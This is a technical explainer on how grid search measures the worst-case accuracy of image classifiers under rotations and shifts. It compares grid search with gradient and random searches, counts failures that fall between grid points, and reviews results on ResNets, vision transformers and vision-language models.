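# Grid search for worst-case image transformations, and the failures it misses between grid points

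## What does a grid search over image transformations measure?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", and gives the highest-scoring class as its answer. Grid search tests whether small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or a shift by a few pixels, make that answer wrong. The tester chooses a regular set of angles and shifts, transforms the image in each of those ways, runs the classifier on each result, and passes the image only if every answer is right.

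Such changes happen unintentionally because cameras tilt and objects are rarely exactly centred in the frame. In aviation, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests a vision pipeline under camera rolls from ±2°, representing ordinary turbulence, to ±30°, the limit of evasive manoeuvres. The usual set-up for such tests comes from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), which showed that small rotations and shifts are enough to make standard classifiers much less accurate. Several later papers copy its choice of transformations and its grid.

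### The transformed image

A few numbers, called the perturbation parameters, fully specify each of these changes. We write θ for the list of parameters and T(x; θ) for the image that results from applying them to an image x. A rotation with a shift has three parameters: an angle α, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. The parameter space Θ is the set of all allowed values of θ. Engstrom and colleagues allowed angles between −30° and 30° and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction, so their parameter space is a three-dimensional box. The largest shift is 3 pixels for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels), and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs at 299 × 299.

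The limits of the box should be narrow enough that a person would still give the transformed image the same label. Researchers mostly set them by eye. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) suggests a more principled approach, which is to measure the range of angles over which people's reaction time in labelling an image stays about constant.

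With the origin at the centre of the image, the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos α − v sin α + δu

v′ = u sin α + v cos α + δv

Software runs this backwards. If it pushed each input pixel to its new place, some output pixels would receive no value at all, a problem that *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) gives as the reason for starting from the output. So for each output pixel the program undoes the shift, undoes the rotation, and looks up the original image at the place where it lands:

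u = (u′ − δu) cos α + (v′ − δv) sin α

v = −(u′ − δu) sin α + (v′ − δv) cos α

That place is seldom the centre of a pixel. Take a rotation of 10° without a shift, and the output pixel ten columns from the centre, at (10, 0). Its source is the point (9.848, −1.736), which falls between four original pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills the gap with a weighted average of those four. In the form that Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, gave it, the original pixel at column m and row n has the weight

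max(0, 1 − |u − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v − n|)

This weight is zero for every pixel a full step or more away. In the example, the weights are 0.624 for the pixel at (10, −2), 0.224 for (10, −1), 0.112 for (9, −2) and 0.040 for (9, −1), which add up to 1. As the angle changes, the weights change continuously, and so does the brightness of each output pixel. (Jaderberg and colleagues also give a simpler rule that copies the nearest pixel, which makes the brightness jump.) Interpolation can also slightly blur the image the classifier receives. For example, a purely horizontal shift of 1.5 pixels replaces each pixel with the mean of two neighbours.

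Some lookups land outside the original image, most obviously in the corners after a rotation, and these places are usually filled with black. This raises a doubt about the test, because a transformation that leaves empty corners also pushes part of the picture out of the frame, and a classifier might fail for lack of information. Engstrom and colleagues checked this with a "black canvas" version, putting a black border around each image before transforming it so that nothing could leave the frame, and the loss of accuracy remained. They also tried mirror padding, which fills the empty places with a reflection of the image, and found that networks trained with one kind of padding did significantly worse when tested with the other.

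The point about which the image rotates matters too. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, had to re-centre each image because rotating about any point other than the centre also shifts the image. All these details are part of the definition of T, so two grid accuracies computed with different padding or interpolation measure slightly different things, even if the angles are the same.

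### The margin and the worst case

Let F_k be the score that the classifier computes for class k, and let y be the correct class. The margin of an image x at the parameter values θ is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

m(θ) = F_y(T(x; θ)) − max over k ≠ y of F_k(T(x; θ))

The classifier is right where the margin m(θ) is positive and wrong where it is negative. For a single image and a single parameter, such as the angle, the margin is a curve, and the classifier fails over any range of angles where the curve is below zero. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) state the worst-case problem in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* as finding the minimum of m(θ) over all of Θ. If that minimum is positive, the classifier is right about the image at every allowed value of θ.

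Engstrom and colleagues instead define the problem as a search for the highest loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. The two versions can disagree, because a correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose there are four classes. At one angle, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.20. Its answer is right, and the usual cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. At another angle, it gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55. Its answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. A search that kept only the angle with the highest loss would report this image as safe. Barbany Mayor's version of grid search avoids this error by ranking any misclassification above any correct answer and using the loss only to break ties. The margin doesn't need this rule, because its sign shows whether the answer is right.

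The minimum has no known formula. The margin depends on θ through the interpolation and then every layer of the network, and it can have many local minima. Grid search computes the margin at each point in a finite, regularly spaced set G inside the box Θ and takes the smallest value.

The standard grid, from Engstrom and colleagues, combines 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles, all equally spaced. With the ends of the ranges included, the angles are 2° apart, and the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 (−3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3) and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues use the same grid and define grid accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every transformation in the grid.

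### An error in one direction

If the classifier gives a wrong answer at some grid point, the failure is real, because the transformation's parameters lie within the allowed range and anyone can recompute the image and confirm that the classifier mislabels it. A finer grid or a better search method would not change that result.

A grid search that finds no failures shows only that the margin is positive at the points of G. The margin could be positive at 2° and 4° but negative from 2.9° to 3.2°, and the test would give the same result as for a classifier with no dip. To rule out such a dip, a tester needs more information, such as a limit on how fast the margin can change between neighbouring points. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) address the same gap in a method for proofs over whole ranges of angles. They first fit bounds on the pixel values at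 sampled angles. Because these bounds may fail between the samples, they then widen them until they hold everywhere.

So grid accuracy can err only by being too high. The argument takes two steps. Call the share of test images with a positive margin everywhere in Θ the worst-case accuracy. An image that is correct everywhere in Θ is also correct at every point of G, because G lies inside Θ; the images that count towards worst-case accuracy are therefore all among those that count towards grid accuracy. Now take a method that tries to prove images safe, and suppose it is sound, which means that it never declares an image robust when some allowed parameter value breaks it. Every image it certifies is then correct everywhere in Θ. Dividing by the number of test images gives

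certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ grid accuracy

The difference between grid accuracy and worst-case accuracy is the share of off-grid failures, the images that pass at every grid point but fail somewhere between them. The difference between worst-case accuracy and certified accuracy is the share of images that are safe but that the method could not prove safe. A tester usually knows only the grid accuracy and the certified accuracy. If these were 90% and 84%, the worst-case accuracy would lie somewhere from 84% to 90%, and at most 6% of the test images could be off-grid failures. If the two are equal, the worst-case accuracy on that test set is the same number.

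The left-hand inequality depends entirely on soundness, which the word "verified" does not guarantee. Wang and colleagues report a verified accuracy based on a lower bound for the margin, but they compute that bound from the steepest slope found between the points their program tried. If the margin falls more steeply elsewhere, the bound can be wrong. They also treat a grid search with a large budget as the "ground truth" for comparing other methods. This is reasonable when nothing better is available, but a grid search still gives only an upper bound.

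Any finite search gives this kind of upper bound, whether it uses grid points, random draws or steps along a gradient, and the search that finds the lowest accuracy gives the tightest bound. A finer grid can't raise the measured accuracy if it keeps all the old points, as it does when every spacing is halved. Yang and colleagues' finer grid, with 10 values per shift and 75 angles, probably doesn't keep them all, because ten equally spaced values from −3 to 3 skip zero. So in principle, an image could fail on their coarse grid and pass on the fine one.

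### The price of a grid

The standard grid has 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 points, and each needs one forward pass, which is one run of the network on one image. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets hold 10,000 images each, so a full evaluation of either takes 7.75 million forward passes, or about 13 minutes at an assumed speed of 10,000 small images a second. A tester who wants only the grid accuracy can finish sooner by stopping on each image at its first failure. Yang and colleagues' finer grid has 7,500 points and needs 75 million passes for the same test set.

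With n values for each of d parameters the grid has n to the power d points, and the exponent soon takes over:

| Values per parameter | 1 parameter | 2 parameters | 3 parameters | 6 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 31 | 31 | 961 | 29,791 | 887,503,681 |

A realistic search can have six parameters. Barbany Mayor adds a shear of up to 20° and separate horizontal and vertical scaling between 0.6 and 1.4 to the rotation and the two shifts. With 31 values per parameter, a grid search over 10,000 test images would need almost 9 trillion forward passes. Barbany Mayor ran the grid only for the three-parameter version and evaluated the networks for the six-parameter version on 10 and 100 random transformations per image. Refining the grid also multiplies the number of points by a factor that grows exponentially with the number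 of parameters. Halving the spacing of the standard grid gives 9 × 9 × 61 = 4,941 points, more than six times as many, and with six parameters the factor approaches 64.

A program that uses earlier results to choose its next point can need far fewer passes in practice, but its worst-case bound is still exponential in d. Wang and colleagues prove that their program GeoRobust, which works this way, comes within ε of the true minimum in at most on the order of (K/ε)^d rounds, where K is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast the margin can change.

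Grid search is feasible for rotations and shifts because three numbers describe them. It is impractical for the perturbations that most research on misleading a classifier with small changes studies, which alter every pixel independently by a tiny amount. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so even a grid with just two settings for each value would have 2 to the power 3,072 points, a number with 925 digits. Rotations and shifts also can't be treated as pixel changes of limited size. Shifting a thin white stroke on a black background by one pixel turns the pixels along it from white to black, the largest change a pixel can undergo, though a person would hardly notice.

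Grid search is feasible for testing a network but not for training one against the worst case, which would require searching for the worst transformation of each image every time it came up. Yang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 80,000 steps with 64 original images per step, or 5.12 million images in all. Searching the standard grid for each would have taken close to 4 billion forward passes, about 500 times as many as one evaluation of the finished network. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that grid search would multiply training time by a factor close to the grid size, easily 100 or 1,000.

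They instead drew 10 random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that updates the network), compared with one of each in ordinary training, and makes training take about six times as long. Using the 775-point grid during training would take 776 passes instead of 2, or 388 times as many. Yang and colleagues similarly used random draws or a few gradient steps during training and the grid for the final test.

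## How much more does a grid find than gradients or random draws?

Running 775 forward passes per image makes sense only if searches that use less compute miss failures that the grid finds. Engstrom and colleagues compared two such searches with the grid on the same networks, over the same ranges of rotations and shifts.

One alternative to a grid is gradient search, the usual way to find small pixel changes that mislead a classifier. With bilinear interpolation, a program can compute which change in the transformation's parameters raises the loss fastest. The search starts from a random transformation, takes a small step in that direction, moves any parameter that has left its allowed range back to the nearest limit, and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues allowed 200 steps. Yang and colleagues, who copied the step sizes for CIFAR-10, give them as 0.3° and 0.03 pixels, so 200 full steps could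 move the search from one end of the angle range to the other.

The other search, "worst of 10", is the ten-draw search from their training method, run on the test images. It takes ten forward passes per image. Gradient search takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes, which is about half the grid's computing time if forward and backward passes take equally long.

### Three searches on the same networks

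For MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues adapted a small convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they used residual networks (ResNets), in which shortcuts carry the signal past groups of layers. The table gives the accuracy of a "standard" version of each network, with the usual training for its dataset, and an "augmented" version, trained on images with random rotations and shifts from the same box as the test.

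| Network | Unchanged images | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.53% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.90% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

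A tester relying on gradients would have estimated the standard CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy at 63%, when it is actually below 3%. In every row, ten random draws lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did, with a fortieth of the compute, but the grid lowered it much further.

Gradient search lowered the accuracy of the standard networks about as much as a single random transformation, which reduces it to 60.93% on CIFAR-10 and 63.39% on ImageNet. The augmented ImageNet network even scored slightly higher under gradient search than on unchanged images. This is less surprising given that the search starts from a random transformation, and that network classifies 68.60% of randomly transformed images correctly. Still, the search should end at a transformation that is clearly harder for the network than the one it started from. Part of the weakness may therefore come from how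 this particular search took its steps, and a better-tuned one might close some of the gap with grid search.

On networks trained with augmentation, random draws find a smaller share of the failures that the grid finds. The grid lowers the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 90 percentage points, and ten random draws lower it by 72. On the augmented network, the grid lowers accuracy by 31 points and ten draws lower it by only 10. Training on random transformations seems to remove mainly the failures that random testing would hit, and to leave those that cover little of the box. The share falls less on ImageNet, from 28 of 45 points to 15 of 33, and hardly changes on MNIST. A random test therefore overstates robustness most for networks trained on random transformations, whose developers are also the most likely to claim robustness.

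The gap was widest for an MNIST network trained to resist small pixel changes. Its accuracy was 98.65% on unchanged images, 81.23% under gradient search, 51.18% under ten random draws and 1.20% under grid search, so robustness to pixel changes evidently did not help against these transformations.

Training on the worst of ten draws raised grid accuracy to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues also combined this training with a vote over the network's predictions on several random transformations of each test image. The combination reached 81.52% on CIFAR-10, where the training range was also slightly wider, and 56.45% on ImageNet.

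Searching rotations and shifts jointly also matters. On the standard MNIST network, a grid of shifts alone leaves 89.80% accuracy and a grid of rotations alone leaves 70.98%, so at most 39.2% (10.2% plus 29.0%) of the test images fail at least one of the two separate tests. The joint grid finds failures on 74.0%, so at least 34.8% of the images pass both separate tests and fail only when a rotation and a shift are combined.

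### Why following the slope fails

Gradient search uses only the slope of the loss at its current point, so it can get stuck on a low peak when the loss has several. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss on randomly chosen images against the rotation angle and a sideways shift, and found surfaces with many separate peaks, most of them low.

Suppose a network mislabels an image only between 21° and 24°, and the search starts at −5°. The loss rises a little towards −8° and falls beyond it. The search climbs to −8° and stays there, although the network still labels the image correctly. The slope there gives no hint of the failure 29° away. A search starting at 19° might find the failure at once, so the result depends largely on the starting point.

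On MNIST the loss surfaces have fewer peaks but also large flat regions. The loss there hardly changes with the angle or the shift, so the gradient barely guides the search.

In the same images, failures are scattered across angles when only the rotation varies. Engstrom and colleagues drew a row for each of 50 random images, with one cell per angle, and coloured the cell red where the network was wrong. The red cells come in separate stretches with correct answers in between, so an image can fail at one angle, pass at a larger one and fail again further on. Increasing the angle until the first failure therefore does not find a limit beyond which every rotation fails, and a correct answer at 10° is no evidence about 8°.

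Testing only the largest rotations and shifts doesn't work either. *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, a shorter workshop paper on MNIST by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, reports which parameter values the grid search selected when combined with tiny pixel changes. Most were at or near the limits of the range, but some were well inside. The workshop paper also has a more extreme version of the main comparison. A grid of 4,900 points, with shifts 1 pixel apart and 100 angles, left an ordinary MNIST network with 0.01% accuracy, against 63.78% under gradient search. This network differs from the MNIST network in the table, so the drop from 26% to 0.01% can't be attributed to the finer grid.

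Gradients work well with thousands of pixels, so their failure with three parameters is surprising. For small pixel changes, earlier work had found that searches from different starting points end at peaks of similar height, so it matters little which peak a search reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that gradients fail here because there are so few parameters. An intuition for this, though not a proof, is that a search gets stuck only where the loss falls in every available direction, and there are far fewer directions to escape along with three parameters than with 3,072 colour values.

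### How much of the space fools an image

Whether ten random draws find a failure depends on how much of the box the failure covers. If an image fails on a share p of the box, all ten draws miss with probability

(1 − p)^10

If an image fails on 20% of the box, ten random draws have an 11% chance of missing every failure. That chance rises to 60% if the image fails on 5% of the box, and to 90% if it fails on 1%. It would take about 300 random draws to have a 95% chance of hitting a region that fills 1% of the box. The standard grid puts about eight of its 775 points in a region of that size on average, though a thin or awkwardly placed region can still lie between grid points.

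For each image that the network classified correctly before any transformation, Engstrom and colleagues measured the fraction of grid points at which the network misclassified the transformed image. They then plotted, for every fraction p, the percentage of these images that fail at p or more of the grid points. The curve's height near p = 0 is the percentage of images with at least one failure, and its height at p = 0.2 is the percentage that fail at a fifth or more of the grid points.

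On MNIST the curve is at about 10% when p is one fifth. The grid accuracy in the table gives the other end of the curve, where 74% of the images that the standard network originally got right fail at one or more grid points. If the 10% also belongs to the standard network, as seems likely, then roughly 64% of the images fail at between 1 and 154 of the 775 points. Most of the images that fail on the grid are therefore ones that the network gets right under the great majority of transformations. This explains how the same network can classify 94.23% of randomly transformed images correctly and have a grid accuracy of 26.02%.

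The accuracy figures on the other datasets suggest a similar unevenness. The standard CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 39% of randomly transformed images. If each image failed on 39% of its box, only 0.7% of images would survive ten draws (0.6093 to the power 10), but 20.13% survived. Some images must therefore fail over most of the box and others over very little of it. At least 17% of the CIFAR-10 test images and at least 47% of the MNIST test images survived the ten draws but fail somewhere on the grid.

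### A replication with a twist

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison of gradient search and grid on a ResNet-32, a residual network with 32 layers, which they trained in three ways. In each case they used a short gradient search during training to find a bad transformation of each image. The first network learned from both the original and the transformed images, and the second from the transformed images alone. The third learned from both and paid a penalty whenever its scores for the two versions differed. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

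| Training | Unchanged images | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and transformed images | 92.19% | 88.84% | 64.26% |
| Transformed images only | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% |
| Both, with a penalty for differing scores | 89.70% | 88.15% | 77.72% |

Gradient search barely lowers the accuracy of the three networks. Grid search lowers it by another 10 to 25 percentage points. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes (65–66% accuracy under gradient search, 33–53% under grid search), and narrower on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (95–96% under gradient search, 85–92% under grid search).

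Gradient search is more misleading about the networks' ranking than about their scores. On CIFAR-10 it puts the third network last, while the grid puts it first by 8 points. A developer who used gradient search to choose between these networks would have picked the wrong one. The networks differ by at most 1.7 points under gradient search, though, so it may be fairer to say that the test hardly distinguishes them.

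The networks had trained against gradient search, which could have taught them to resist that search in particular, so this may not be a pure replication. However, gradient search also did badly on the networks of Engstrom and colleagues, which had no such training.

The same weak search is still useful in training. When the model was trained on transformed images with the penalty for differing scores, choosing those images with five gradient steps gave a grid accuracy of 77.80%, compared with 75.90% for choosing the worst of ten random draws. Training examples apparently don't have to be the worst ones to be useful.

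### Newer models

All the networks discussed so far date from 2017 to 2019. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them all, and some have been trained on billions of images. Neither change has removed the gap between a random transformation and the worst one.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) has the closest recent counterpart to the old tests. It tried every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction, 169 in all, on ImageNet images 224 pixels wide. The shifts were cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge came back at the opposite edge and no content was lost. The accuracy of XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, and that of the smaller XCiT-Nano fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. A single random shift changes XCiT-Small's answer on only 8.6% of images. The losses are smaller than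 those of the ResNet-50 in 2017, but the test is also milder, because it includes no rotations and moves the image by less than 3% of its width.

Michaeli and Soudry also tested a variant of XCiT-Nano whose design makes it immune to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. Its accuracy therefore stayed at 68.4% on the whole-pixel grid, but it fell to 62.9% on a grid of half-pixel shifts. Because whole-pixel shifts don't affect this network, the 169 half-pixel points amount to only four different tests (no offset, half a pixel sideways, half a pixel vertically, or both), and those were enough to cause the 5.5-point drop. Their own redesign scored 70.5% on unchanged images, 69.9% on the whole-pixel grid and 69.5% on the half-pixel grid. However, it takes longer to train, and training time for the larger model rose from 69 to 487 hours.

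*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested two widely used models of the early 2020s on shifts that imitate a moving camera, where one strip of the scene leaves the frame and another enters. The models were OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. At a shift size of 9 pixels, OpenCLIP's label stays the same for 90.54% of images under a random shift, but for only 65.25% under the worst allowed shift. For DINOv2 the figures are 95.87% and 84.16%. The gap between random and worst-case shifts is smaller for single-pixel shifts, at 9 points for OpenCLIP and 4 for DINOv2, since a wider range includes more shifts that might change the label. These percentages are shares of unchanged labels, right or wrong, so they are not directly comparable with grid accuracy.

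Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, show the same pattern in coarser tests. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, applied eight horizontal cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels to each image. Only 8% of the shifts changed GPT-4o's answer, but at least one shift changed its answer for 19% of the images. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. In one example, a smaller model was asked whether a picture contains two monarch butterflies, and a two-pixel shift changed its answer from "yes" to "no".

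Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer small model, is no more stable. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found that 6.2% of shifts changed the model's answer, and 16.8% of images had at least one shift that did. For rotations the figures were 12.2% and 16.6%. Shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones, but they also turned 618 wrong answers into right ones. These changes nearly cancel out in average accuracy, whereas a worst-case test counts all 694 new errors. The larger models in the study were more accurate but no less sensitive.

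"Worst case" can refer to the worst setting for a whole dataset rather than for each image. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) runs vision-language models under 133 corruption settings and reports a "worst-case drop", which is the largest fall in average accuracy under any one setting. Suppose a model is right about all 100 test images, but one setting makes it wrong about 20 of them and another makes it wrong about a different 20. The largest drop is 20 points, but the model is right under both settings on only 60 images. Accuracy under the worst single setting is never lower than accuracy with each image scored at its own worst setting, and it can be much higher.

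No one seems to have published a joint grid search over rotations and shifts on a model from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images by 30° either way and, in a separate experiment, in steps of 30° around the full circle. They deliberately avoided a dense scan. The recent shift tests compare the worst case with random shifts, not with gradient search. It is therefore still unclear whether gradient search would do as badly on a current vision transformer as it did on a ResNet in 2017.

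## How often do failures sit between grid points?

A grid search misses any failure that lies entirely between its points. The obvious way to count these failures is to run a finer grid on the same networks and measure how much further the accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues did this for part of their evaluation, comparing the standard grid of 775 points with their finer one of 7,500 (10 values per shift and 75 angles). No one else seems to have published such a comparison for rotations and shifts together.

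### 775 points against 7,500

Yang and colleagues trained these networks in the same three ways as the networks in their comparison with gradient search. Instead of taking gradient steps, though, they chose the worst of ten random transformations of each training image. In the table, "both" means original and transformed images, and the penalty is for differing scores. The accuracies are averages over five training runs. The last column gives the drop as a share of the images that passed the coarse grid.

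| Dataset and training | 775 points | 7,500 points | Drop (points) | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, both | 88.83% | 88.02% | 0.81 | 0.9% |
| SVHN, transformed only | 89.75% | 89.29% | 0.46 | 0.5% |
| SVHN, both with penalty | 92.17% | 91.79% | 0.38 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 68.14% | 65.69% | 2.45 | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, transformed only | 70.35% | 68.28% | 2.07 | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10, both with penalty | 75.89% | 74.58% | 1.31 | 1.7% |
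| CIFAR-100, both | 35.93% | 33.62% | 2.31 | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-100, transformed only | 38.21% | 36.04% | 2.17 | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100, both with penalty | 49.30% | 47.95% | 1.35 | 2.7% |

Yang and colleagues write that accuracy "only decreases slightly" on the finer grid, and they used the coarse grid for all their other experiments. That seems fair for ranking training methods, which was their purpose, because the three methods rank in the same order on both grids for every dataset. The coarse grid seems less suitable for estimating worst-case accuracy. About 245 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images passed on the coarse grid but failed on the finer one, a drop of 2.45 points, which is larger than the 2.21-point gap between the first two training methods. On CIFAR-100, about one in sixteen of the images that the first network passed on the coarse grid failed on the finer one.

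In proportion to the failures it finds, the coarse grid misses about as many on the network trained with the penalty as on the first network. The first CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.44% of unchanged images correctly. The coarse grid lowers its accuracy by 25.3 points and the finer grid by 27.75, which is 9.7% more. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty, the loss is 8.6% larger with the finer grid. The corresponding increases, in the same order, are 10.5% and 9.0% on SVHN, and 6.2% and 7.0% on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues point out that the penalty makes the drop from the coarse grid to the finer one smaller, but the network trained with it also has fewer failures to begin with.

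All of these figures are probably too low, because the two grids have few points in common. If both are evenly spaced and include the ends of every range, they share only the shifts of −3 and 3 pixels in each direction and the angles −30°, 0° and 30°, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 points. An image that fails only at some of the other 763 coarse points passes the finer grid, so

newly found failures = drop in accuracy + images that fail only on the coarse grid

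The last term can't be negative, so the finer grid added at least 2.45 points of failures. Images sensitive to blur could plausibly fail on the coarse grid but not on the finer one. Without rotation, the coarse grid's 1.5-pixel shifts blur the image as much as bilinear interpolation can, and none of the finer grid's shifts includes a half pixel.

The finer grid also has gaps of about 0.81° and 0.67 pixels between its points. All nine results come from networks trained against rotations and shifts. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues has a grid accuracy of only 9.52%, so a finer search could lower it by at most 9.52 percentage points. But among the images that pass its grid search, the share that fail between grid points could well be higher than 3.6%.

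### Whole pixels, half pixels and twelfths

A comparison is cleaner if the finer grid keeps every point of the coarse one, because any drop in worst-case accuracy then comes entirely from new failures. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) compares two such grids on ImageNet, but only for cyclic shifts. The coarse grid has 961 shifts, covering every whole number of pixels from 1 to 31 along each axis. The finer grid has 3,969, covering every multiple of half a pixel from 0.5 to 31.5. It extends half a pixel further at each end, so a few of the new failures could lie just outside the coarse range. The paper uses sinc interpolation for the half-pixel shifts, which avoids the blur of bilinear interpolation.

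The tests covered ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, and a version of it with adaptive polyphase sampling (APS). Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through their layers by keeping, for example, only every second position. APS chooses which positions to keep based on the image content, so a whole-pixel cyclic shift leaves the output unchanged. The most recent figures of this kind come from the shift-immune XCiT networks that Michaeli and Soudry tested in 2025, which use the same technique.

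| Network | Whole-pixel grid | Half-pixel grid | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 76.63% | 73.65% | 3.9% |
| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.11% | 79.68% | 3.0% |
| XCiT-Small with APS | 81.3% | 78.2% | 3.8% |
| XCiT-Nano with APS | 68.4% | 62.9% | 8.0% |

These shares are similar to those for rotations and shifts on CIFAR, even though the networks are larger and the images have far more pixels.

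Michaeli and colleagues also tried a finer set of shifts, consisting of all fractions of a pixel with denominators up to 12. That gives 46 values per direction and 2,116 combinations, none of which moves the image by more than one pixel along either axis. The worst-case accuracy of ConvNeXt with APS fell to 76.31%. The whole-pixel grid, with 961 points spread over 31 pixels, had found no failures in this network, yet 7.1% of the images that passed on that grid fail at some shift within a single pixel. The second refinement also found more new failures than the first, lowering accuracy by a further 3.37 percentage points after the first lowered it by 2.43.

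Ordinary ConvNeXt scored higher on the fractional grid (77.82%) than on the whole-pixel grid (76.63%) because the fractional grid covers a much smaller range. A smaller range also made the ordinary XCiT-Nano look more robust. Its accuracy was 50.9% on Michaeli and Soudry's whole-pixel grid, which reaches 6 pixels, and 52.9% on their half-pixel grid, which reaches only 3.

A network's behaviour under whole-pixel shifts does not predict its behaviour under fractional ones. Michaeli and Soudry tested publicly available models with realistic whole-pixel shifts, where part of the scene leaves the frame, and found that ViT-Base, a plain vision transformer, lost the most accuracy. With bilinear shifts in steps of a sixth of a pixel, ViT-Base did better than XCiT, Swin and CvT, the three hybrid designs that had beaten it on whole-pixel shifts.

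Shifts of less than a pixel also cause more failures when the image is already degraded. Michaeli and colleagues applied fractional shifts to ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with noise, blur and similar corruptions added at five strengths. They report that the relative loss of accuracy from these shifts rose from 5% to as much as 23% at the highest strength, evidently for the networks not designed to be immune to such shifts. A count of off-grid failures on clean photographs may therefore underestimate how often they occur with a camera in bad weather.

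### The odds of missing an interval

How likely a grid is to miss a failure depends on the failure's width. Suppose an image fails for all angles in one interval of width w, and the grid angles are h apart. If w is at least h, the grid cannot miss it. If w is smaller, look at the first grid angle to the right of the interval's left end. Its distance from that end is somewhere between 0 and h, and if the interval's position has nothing to do with the grid, every distance is equally likely. The grid finds the failure only if the distance is at most w, which has probability w/h. So

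probability of a miss = 1 − w/h

A grid with the standard spacing of 2° misses a failure 0.5° wide 75% of the time. The probability that k random angles all miss a failure of width w is (1 − p)^k, as given earlier, where p is w divided by the length of the range. The table compares the grid with random angles for the range from −30° to 30°.

| Width of the failure | 31 angles, 2° apart | 75 angles, 0.81° apart | 31 random angles |
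|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 95% | 88% | 95% |
| 0.5° | 75% | 38% | 77% |
| 1° | 50% | 0% | 59% |
| 2° | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 4° | 0% | 0% | 12% |

With the same number of tests, a grid is much better than random angles at finding wide failures and hardly better at finding narrow ones.

The grid also loses much of its advantage over random angles when the failure is split into several intervals. A 2° grid misses a single failing interval 1.5° wide 25% of the time. If the same total width is split into three separate 0.5° intervals whose positions are unrelated, the grid misses all three with probability 0.75³, or 42%. For 31 random angles, only the total width matters, so the chance of a miss is 46% in both cases.

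With three parameters, the chance of a hit is the product of the three ratios w/h, counting any ratio above 1 as 1. A failing region 1° wide and 0.75 pixels wide in each shift direction spans half the spacing of the standard CIFAR-10 grid along every parameter, so the grid misses it with probability 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. The same number of random draws, 775, misses it 82% of the time. Random draws do better because most of the standard grid lies on the surface of the box. Only 3 of the 5 values for each shift and 29 of the 31 angles are inside the limits, so only 3 × 3 × 29 = 261 of the 775 points are in the interior. The other 514 have at least one parameter at its limit. This may be sensible, since the failures that grid search selects on MNIST are mostly near the limits, but it leaves the interior thinly covered.

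Yang and colleagues' finer grid can't miss a region of that size. If many images each failed in only one such region, the finer grid should have found about seven new failures for each one the coarse grid caught. It found about one new failure for every ten the coarse grid caught. Most of the images that fail must therefore fail over larger regions or in many places. The comparison doesn't measure how many images fail only in regions much smaller than 0.81° by 0.67 pixels, because both grids would usually miss those.

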